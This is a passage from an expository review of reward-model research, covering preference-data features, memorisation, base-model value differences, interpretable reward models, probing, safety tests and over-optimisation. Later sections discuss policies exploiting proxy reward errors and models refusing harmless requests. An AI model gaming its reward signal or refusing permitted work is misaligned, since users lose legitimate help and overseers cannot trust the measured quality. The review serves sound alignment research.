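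After reading examples behind the sustainability result, Movva and colleagues concluded that people rejected the environmental advice because it had nothing to do with their questions. The list alone could suggest hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of Community Alignment's labellers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down sustainability in general, even when a user asks about it.

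Measured as improvement over chance, the features predict people's choices about two thirds as well as a trained reward model, so they miss a good deal of what a reward model learns. But they seem to capture some of people's actual reasons. When labellers explained a choice in writing, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

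The evidence above is correlational, but Movva and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature for refusing harmful requests was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2%, and its results on the other subsets stayed within the margin of error. A small, identifiable group of votes was therefore responsible for much of the preference for unsafe answers. The higher score doesn't show that the new model can recognise harmful requests, since a general preference for refusals would also raise it.

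### What reward models take from the data

OpenAssistant released one reward model trained on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and another trained on the same three plus HH-RLHF. Comparing them can show how adding HH-RLHF changes what a model prefers. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. A model might pick up the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, by accident.

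Revel and colleagues then compared texts within a pair to estimate each feature's "imprint", the number of points it adds to the score when the other features stay the same. The imprint for harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without HH-RLHF and +2.09 in the model trained with it. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The added data very probably caused the change in harmlessness, because the two models' scores cover similar ranges and a change of scale couldn't reverse a sign anyway. Some doubt remains because OpenAssistant trained the models, and the researchers couldn't check that nothing else differed.

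The second model still disagreed with people on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance". The table splits the pairs by whether each model scored the chosen answer higher.

| Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
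| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

"Resistance" is a misleading term because many of these pairs give the model no clear instruction to resist. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of all pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so the agreement rates in the table can only refer to the rest. When the researchers read pairs, they often couldn't tell the two answers apart. A reward model that matches 74% of human choices agrees with people about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another, so it may have learned most of what it could from the data.

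In the pairs that both reward models got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the human choice about two-thirds of the time. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shared idea of helpfulness and harmlessness in their original training on text. Careless human labelling would produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Some of the study's own labels are also uncertain, since other language models sometimes labelled the same texts differently.

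When a language model rephrased the texts in 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with people fell slightly, from 74% to 71%. Among the stylistic changes, only a change in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant effect. If rewording made a chosen text sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected one rose by 13%.

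### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit a human choice by applying a general rule or by memorising that particular pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the difference:

memorisation = (average probability of the human choice when the pair was in the training data) − (average probability when it was not)

If reward models give the human choice in a pair a probability of 90% when trained with that pair and 40% when trained without it, the pair's memorisation is 0.5. A high value means that the models did not learn to predict this choice from the rest of the data.

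To estimate both averages, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different parts of PRISM and 25 on different parts of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They kept each person's choices together, so a model couldn't learn someone's taste from one pair and apply it to a held-out pair. They then looked for features that predict memorisation, using the datasets' own records and 84 automatic labels per answer.

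In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, and did much worse on unseen pairs where the person had chosen an answer from a different one. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the dataset. I think this is only partly right, because people also preferred those chatbots overall, and better chatbots write better answers. The preference is clearly a fault when a usually weak chatbot writes the better answer. The correlations Fein and colleagues reported with particular models' writing styles could likewise reflect either an artefact or a real difference in quality.

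In Community Alignment, where one chatbot wrote all the responses, the person's education mattered more. The models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education than choices by other people. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment round meant to bring in more of them. Their English and topics were similar to other participants', so Verhoeven and colleagues attributed the difference to how the dataset was collected. But these people may want different answers, or they may have chosen less consistently. If they do want different answers, a policy trained on such a reward model would serve them worse.

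The models also relied on simple rules for unseen pairs. They predicted that people would choose the longer or more complex answer and the one that complied with the request. When people chose a short answer or a refusal, the models usually predicted the choice correctly only after training on that pair. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the chosen answer was a single word.

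In both datasets, the models' confidence rose most on training pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer, but their performance on similar unseen pairs barely improved. This is the most surprising result, because a model might be expected to learn such easy pairs from general rules and memorise only the close calls. The training loss partly explains the pattern in PRISM, since it included a term that required a wider score gap where people had expressed a stronger preference. Community Alignment's loss had no such term, so this can't be the whole explanation.

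These experiments probably exaggerate how much an ordinary reward model memorises. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, but accuracy on unseen pairs was best after the first and then fell, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The base model was also small, with one billion parameters, although a shorter run on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave very similar results. All the main runs used the same base model, so they can't show what it contributed to the preferences.

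### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward models built on different base models have different values. Their main tool was a psychological dictionary that sorts words into two groups. "Agency" words are about achieving one's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". "Communion" words are about relationships with others, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have used such lists to show that letters of recommendation describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. The dictionary contains word stems such as "achiev*", which the team completed by hand to get 963 words, 162 of them nouns.

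The team had the ten reward models from its earlier token search score the words as answers to 54 questions about the best or worst thing. The 27 positive questions combine three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three scopes ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word. The 27 negative questions use "worst", "most terrible" and "most bad" instead. For each model and question, the team ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each group. Using ranks avoids the scale problem that affects comparisons with opinion polls.

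For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for negative questions, so they depend on the question and don't reflect a general preference for certain words.

The effect size (Cohen's d) was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the two families' averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the family that favours a group of words would rank higher than a random result from the other family about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a lot. The difference is also relative, because both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency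 words.

A second dictionary covers five moral concerns. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed under negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher for positive questions also did so for negative ones, so those results may reflect a tendency to score the words highly as answers to either kind of question rather than a preference for what the words describe.

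### The same pattern in the base models

The ten reward models differ in developer and training data as well as in base model, so comparing them can't alone identify the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities that two of the base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to words as the next token after each question. They used the 82 nouns from the dictionary that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for negative questions. Both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to continue text showed these differences, so they existed before any training on human preferences.

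To see what else separates the two models, the researchers treated Llama as a trained version of Gemma and calculated the implicit reward, which is proportional to log(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Applied to a whole vocabulary, this gives absurd results. A scrap of code with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁸ gets a log-ratio of 9.2, though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

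score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The scrap of code now scores almost zero. A word with p = 0.05 and q = 0.40 has a log-ratio of only 2.1 but a score of 0.47, so it ranks far above the code.

The team tested this score by training a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those words took the top ten places. The weighted score is no longer the reward for which Llama would be the optimal policy, because the weighting changes the formula. It is better understood as a way to list the largest visible differences between two models' answers.

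For the question about the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring token in the direction of Llama was "Freedom". In the direction of Gemma, it was the pair of asterisks that marks bold type, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with the size of either model. Larger base models therefore don't seem to converge on the same answer, at least to this question.

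### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs published by Skywork, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, the team saved a copy of the model and used it to score the whole vocabulary.

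| Reward models | Preference pairs | Gap between base models at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, Skywork data | 77,000 | Narrower than at the start, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 53,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by outside developers | Over 630,000 | Large |

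On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, shrank over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed about the same for the remaining 5,500. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". Training on more data narrowed the gap, and the choice between the two datasets made little difference.

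The figure of 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, that gap seemed to widen during training. The last row's two outside models, which are among the original ten and share a developer, show a striking gap despite far more data. But their developer used a special training method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. This method may also preserve the base model's preferences, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few for ordinary training.

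Because the data and settings were the same, the choice of base model caused the differences in these runs. This contradicts the assumption that a reward model's preferences come only from the collected data. The two reward models learned from the same people's choices but rank words differently, so at least one misrepresents those people. The experiments don't show which, because nobody asked those people how they would rank the words.

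The runs provide less evidence about what in a base model is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in training text, vocabulary, size and design, and no run varied these separately. The evidence also covers only three families of base models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, two dimensions of value, and one-word answers. Each combination of base model and amount of data seems to have had a single run, so we don't know how much the gap would vary by chance. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models or demonstrate harm to users. A Llama-based reward model might score an answer higher for advising someone to take a job abroad rather than stay with an ageing parent, but this has not been tested.

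Movva and colleagues' idea of measurable preferences may explain why training on 77,000 pairs did not close this gap, while relabelling 1,000 votes greatly changed how another reward model scored refusals. Many pairs in Chatbot Arena differ in whether the chatbot refuses, so a reward model can learn a lot about refusals from them. If few Skywork pairs contrast personal achievement with relationships, training on them would do little to change the preference the model started with. Someone could test this by counting such pairs, then adding more of them and repeating the runs.

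### Base models and trained policies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion about policies around the same time. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in all eight combinations of model, dataset (HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback) and method (DPO or PPO). At regular points in training, they gave each policy short scenes about politeness. In one, somebody has baked a cake that deserves, for example, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The policy picks from eight replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

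A model from cognitive science, first built to explain how people answer such questions, then estimates how much weight the policy gives to conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker. Qwen gave more weight to the truth than Llama did, whichever dataset and algorithm the researchers used. Training on UltraFeedback pushed both models towards the truth, while training on HH-RLHF pushed both towards kindness. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the two base models never converged. Christian and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their own runs on the Skywork data.

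The study is good evidence that the base model's influence persists, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the preference data. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so switching datasets did not change the reward. ArmoRM had itself been trained on parts of both datasets. Only the DPO runs learned directly from the preference pairs in each dataset, and in those runs the data made a bigger difference to the weight on kindness. Each run also made only one pass through the data.

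The two papers also show why one-word preferences are a poor basis for predicting behaviour. Among Christian and colleagues' reward models, the one built on Qwen ranked words about relationships highest. Among Murthy and colleagues' policies, those built on Qwen generally gave less weight to the listener's feelings than those built on Llama. Anyone using the word rankings to predict which policy would give the kinder answer about the cake would probably have been wrong. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the tests measure different things.

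## Evidence from inside the reward model

Training experiments can trace a preference to the data or the base model, but they don't show how the finished network turns a particular answer into a score. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers fed into the last layer, but most of these numbers have no obvious meaning. If researchers could replace them with features that people can name, they might learn whether an answer scored well for its facts or for its bold type. They might also notice preferences that nobody had thought to test.

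### A score built from sparse features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SARM, a reward model of this kind. Its features, unlike a rubric fitted from outside, are used to calculate the score.

1. The researchers take a Llama 3 language model and read its internal numbers halfway through the network, at the last token of a text. The 8-billion-parameter version has 4,096 of them.
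2. They train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to analyse preference data, on 50 million text sequences. Its encoder turns the internal numbers into activations for 16 times as many features (65,536) and sets all but the 192 largest to zero. Because each text can use only a few features, the features tend to specialise.
3. They then keep only the encoder and the lower half of the language model, and give each feature a weight. They train these weights and the lower half of the model on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual loss.

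The score is the sum of each feature's activation z multiplied by its weight w:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Suppose an answer solves a maths problem but insults the user, and only three features are active. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 3.0 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Offensive tone | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
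| Score | | | +1.2 |

Doubling the weight for offensive tone would lower the score to −0.3 but would not affect answers in which that feature is inactive. A real SARM score can be the sum of 192 such products, so the three largest may account for only a small part of it.

GPT-4o named the features after reading texts that activated them. The features it labelled "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights, and the ones it labelled "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" have negative weights. A developer would hope for these signs, but some of the labels fit the sample texts badly. The texts for the ethics feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", and those for the offensive feature include a mild joke about beer and sausages. If the ethics feature mainly detects polite closing remarks, raising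 its weight would reward politeness.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could edit a preference. They found a safety feature using the method from *SAFER* (2025), which selects features whose activations differ most between chosen and rejected answers to safety prompts. They then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the correct answers to safety prompts and barely changed for the other answers.

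Under the formula, changing a weight always changes some scores, so the useful evidence is which answers' scores changed. The feature may detect refusals rather than safety, because the correct Safety answers in RewardBench 2 decline the request. The comparison group also combines wrong answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject, so a rise in the scores of the wrong safety answers would be easy to miss.

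The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model almost twice its size. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the largest model's score to 68.4, so the pretrained features help. But the comparison lacks an ordinary reward model built on the same half of Llama and trained on the same pairs, which is needed to measure any loss of accuracy properly.

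### Reward models with named heads

An older approach gives the reward model several outputs, called heads, and trains each to predict ratings of one named quality. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which has 19 such heads.

| Source of the ratings | Labels |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
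| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Three other datasets | One overall rating each |

A small additional network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each head a weight g. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a dangerous request, the gate can put most of the weight on safety, and for a maths problem on helpfulness. The score is

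r = sum over all heads of gᵢ · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

ArmoRM includes the second term because most heads' scores rose with verbosity. The team chose each λ so that the corrected head had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model whose network it reuses, so naming the heads did not lower accuracy on that benchmark.

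The design lets a developer see where a score comes from. In an example from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a developer who saw that a score was 40% helpfulness and 60% length would recognize a length bias and could then change the proportions.

But a label only records which ratings a head learned to predict. ArmoRM has two heads for the helpfulness of general answers because the ratings come from two datasets with different criteria, one rated by about 200 people in the United States and the other by GPT-4. Its honesty head predicts GPT-4's honesty ratings. The labels also cover only qualities that somebody decided to rate. For example, none of the 19 covers the gender stereotypes that Ghazaryan and Dönmez found ArmoRM favours.

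Zhang and colleagues add that each head is a black box, and that rating many qualities is expensive. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) tries to reduce this cost by having the training procedure select the most informative ratings to collect.

### Testing the labels

An informal audit in 2026 checked how often each ArmoRM head gave a higher score to the answer people had chosen. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only 1 of the 19 heads reached the audit's pass mark of 65%, although a few others were above chance. On the first RewardBench, 17 heads passed, and 18 passed on pairs made from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer.

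Agreement with people's overall choices is a poor test of a label, so the low scores on HH-RLHF don't prove that the labels are false. The verbosity head agreed with people on only 39% of these pairs, but so would a perfect measure of verbosity if people had chosen the less verbose answer 61% of the time. On 200 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the head scored the more verbose answer higher 95% of the time, so the problem for this label was the test data. The evidence for the helpfulness label is weaker, because that head picked the more helpful answer in only 67% of the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness.

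The audit can't settle the question for most of the other heads, because it seems to have mislabeled some of them. It reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is on Wang, Xiong and colleagues' list. Its finding that the "safety" head was near chance on HH-RLHF may therefore be about a different head. A better test would use counterfactual pairs. If an edit makes an answer less honest and changes nothing else, the honesty score should fall more than the other 18 scores.

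Some researchers already rely on the heads' labels. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on combinations of ArmoRM's heads, then evaluated it with five of ArmoRM's heads. A test like this won't reveal whether a head measures something other than what its label says.

### What probes can find

Researchers can also check what information an ordinary reward model's internal numbers contain. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, MRMBench. Its six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a simple classifier to predict people's ratings of an answer from the numbers just before the last layer. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per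 task, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version has three.

The best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6% on the easy version, while a baseline reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on open preference data averaged 75.2%. Even high accuracy doesn't show that a quality affects the score, because the classifier may use information that the last layer ignores.

No reward model ranked high on all six MRMBench tasks, and Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to capture several preferences at once. Their published scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Excluding the baselines, five of the eleven reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, which would happen if 90.9% of the test answers had the same label and the classifiers always chose it. RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version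 and 45.5% in the hard one. These add up to 100%, as they would if its classifier always answered "harmful" in one version and "harmless" in the other. Yet this model shares the highest easy score for correctness, 74.5%, so a classifier may reach the top rank without detecting any difference between answers. MRMBench needs a baseline that always gives the most common label. The harmlessness scores are better evidence that models differ, because they range from 54.5% to 90.9%.

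The same paper proposes "inference-time probing" to show which preferences a particular score relies on. The researchers group the reward model's internal numbers for rated answers into clusters for each of the six qualities, then measure a new answer's distance from the centre of each cluster. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb is close to the harmlessness clusters. They interpret a short distance as reliance on that quality, but distance measures only how similar the internal numbers are, not what determines the score.

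Distance may be more useful as a warning that an answer is unusual. When the researchers left out answers far from every cluster during PPO training, the trained policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The policy won about 57% with standard training and 54.3% when they left out the same number of answers at random. This suggests reward scores are less reliable for unusual answers, whichever qualities those scores depend on.

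### Changing the internals

Finding a readable feature in a reward model doesn't show that the feature affects the score. Testing that requires changing the feature and seeing whether the score changes. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) showed how much the results of observation and intervention can differ. The Skywork and ArmoRM models he studied each have 64 main parts, two per layer. Nadaf first calculated how much each part adds to an answer's score. He then replaced each part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the other answer and measured how much the score changed.

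The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last part of the network added the most to the score, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Nadaf suggests that parallel parts compensate for a missing one, but no part comes after the last one to compensate for it. The last part may instead add about the same amount to both answers' scores, which would not create a preference.

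Interventions can mislead too. The biggest change in that pair, about 30 points, came from replacing part of the first layer. This probably scrambled the text for every later layer, so the change is weak evidence of where the preference is. The correlations are also rough, since they come from only three pairs per model.

Even when adding a direction to a reward model's activations changes the score, the direction's label may not fully describe what it captures. Nadaf extracted directions for "confidence" and "hedging" from contrasting texts, and adding either one to the Skywork model's activations raised the score. The two labels are near opposites, so at least one of the directions probably captures something else as well.

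In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with headings, lists and bold type, each with a plain version in the same words. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set these features to zero in six Llama-based reward models, without retraining the models.

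The researchers tested the edited models on RM-Bench, which varies whether the correct or the incorrect answer has the better formatting. The table shows average accuracy over the six models.

| Formatting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better in the correct answer | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Equal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Better in the incorrect answer | 46.2% | 53.5% |

This is good evidence that the features affect the score, because accuracy changed in the expected directions and hardly changed when the formatting was equal. But the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank only from 42 points to 30, so most of the models' sensitivity to presentation remained.

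Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the models' activations. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that sparse features are necessary. That conclusion is too general, because Fein and colleagues removed the hedging penalty with a linear probe without changing average accuracy.

One of the formatting features shows why labels need checking. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but in the sample texts the feature responds to the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type. A developer who relied on the label might think the reward model favours informative summaries.

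*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applied sparse features to rewordings that reverse a reward model's choice. The features distinguished the reworded pairs from the originals much better than the raw internal numbers did. However, the features may just detect the rewriting model's style, so this result alone doesn't explain the reversals. Suppressing the most affected features is a stronger test, and it restored some of the original choices but lowered general accuracy for some models.

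A feature can also matter much more in one reward model than in another. Sun and colleagues identified formatting features in a Skywork model and removed them from two other reward models. Accuracy on pairs with equal formatting fell from 73.8% to 63.4% in a model built on Tulu 3, but by only about one point in URM. Finding features in one reward model therefore does not show how much another depends on them, even when both come from the Llama family.

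## From reward scores to harmful behaviour

A reward model's preference may become stronger or disappear in the policy trained on its scores, so whether a bias reaches users depends on both the scores and how developers use them.

### Safety tests

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues proposed two safety tests for reward models. One compares the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral texts. The other looks for strings with unexpectedly high or low scores, because a policy might exploit them during training.

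For the first test, benchmarks pair a refusal with a compliant answer to the same prompt, so that the scores are comparable. The refusal should score higher when the request is dangerous, and the compliant answer should score higher when the request is harmless but sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The table shows how often four reward models ranked such pairs correctly on the first *RewardBench*. The last row comes from *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025).

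| Reward model | Dangerous requests (154) | Harmless requests (250) | "Do Not Answer" requests (136) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B | 96.1% | 85.6% | 56.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 97.4% | 89.2% | 61.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% | 61.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 77.2% |

The last column also consists of questions that a chatbot should refuse, yet accuracy there is 18 to 40 points lower than in the first. Any claim that a reward model "prefers refusing harmful requests" should therefore specify which requests it covers. Formatting also affects whether a reward model prefers an answer or a refusal. On the harmless requests in *RM-Bench* (2024), InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the answer to the refusal 95% of the time when the answer had the more elaborate formatting, but only 49% when the refusal did.

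More recent reward models do well on dangerous requests. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, the leading models scored between 88% and 97% on Safety, though a model that simply favoured refusals would also score well.

Good results on dangerous requests are weak evidence about harmless ones, at least for finished language models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 of these models and reports a correlation of −0.03 between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. With so few models, the true correlation could lie between about −0.46 and 0.41, but individual models still support the point. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

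Reward models that learn from users' reactions are at particular risk of learning to penalize justified refusals, because users often dislike them. The pipeline in *WildReward* (2026) treats messages such as "Thanks, this solves it" as praise, and has a language model check each refusal. The language model marks a refusal as correct if the request was harmful and as a false refusal if the request was harmless.

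The searches by Christian and colleagues and by Pathmanathan and Huang amount to the second test from 2023. Both found many strange scores, but these affect training only if the policy can produce the text that receives them.

### How a small bias grows or vanishes

Suppose a policy answers a question about headaches, and one answer in ten recommends a particular brand of painkiller. The answers' real quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and is unrelated to the brand. The reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 1 point for naming the brand. This bonus is about a third of a standard deviation, smaller than any of the dialect gaps Mire and colleagues measured on translated answers.

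Now a developer uses best-of-n to choose the answer that the user sees. An answer without the brand can score at most 10, but one with it can reach 11. Only 1% of all answers score above 10, and all of them name the brand. If the sample contains one, a branded answer wins. If not, the winner names the brand about 10% of the time. For n of 2 or more, the brand's share of the winning answers is very close to

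share = 1 − 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ

| Answers sampled (n) | Winners that name the brand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 93% |

The selected answer's quality is always within 1 point of the best in the sample. Someone checking the selected answers for medical quality would find them good and might overlook the advertising.

The result depends heavily on how often the brand appears in the policy's answers before selection. If it appeared in only one answer in 1,000, it would appear in 0.7% of the answers selected at n = 64. If it never appeared, selection could not introduce it.

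The top of the score range matters as much. If quality followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, most answers would be mediocre and a few would be far better than the rest. Unbranded answers could then also score far above 10, and the brand's share would never exceed 14%, however large n became. An average score gap of 1 point could lead to either outcome.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for leaving the starting model limits how much the bonus can change the policy. By the policy formula, the bonus multiplies the odds of naming the brand by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The brand's share rises from 10% to 15% with β = 2, to 45% with β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. To predict what a bias will do, a developer needs to know how often the policy already shows the feature, how the policy's scores are spread, and how strongly training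 will optimise for reward.

### Over-optimisation

Optimising harder against a reward model can also lower the overall quality of the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

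They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. It falls back to zero when d reaches 5, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before any selection. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction with n up to 60,000.

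Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting answers with high proxy scores would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise. The decline suggests that the proxy's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. In this set-up, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and did not produce a better policy at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a divergence limit that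 is safe for one method can't be used for the other.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

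Newer work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K), approximately

The rule implies that a developer should let the policy drift about as far as log M. A tighter limit gives up possible gains, while a looser one risks over-optimisation. The rule also implies that adding data has sharply diminishing returns, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

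Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Their formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, even when noise flipped a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

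In both gold-model studies, "real quality" means the score of another reward model. If the gold model has a bias, the proxies learn it from the labels, and growth in that bias appears as improvement on the curves. With more data from the same source, the proxies would only learn the bias more precisely.

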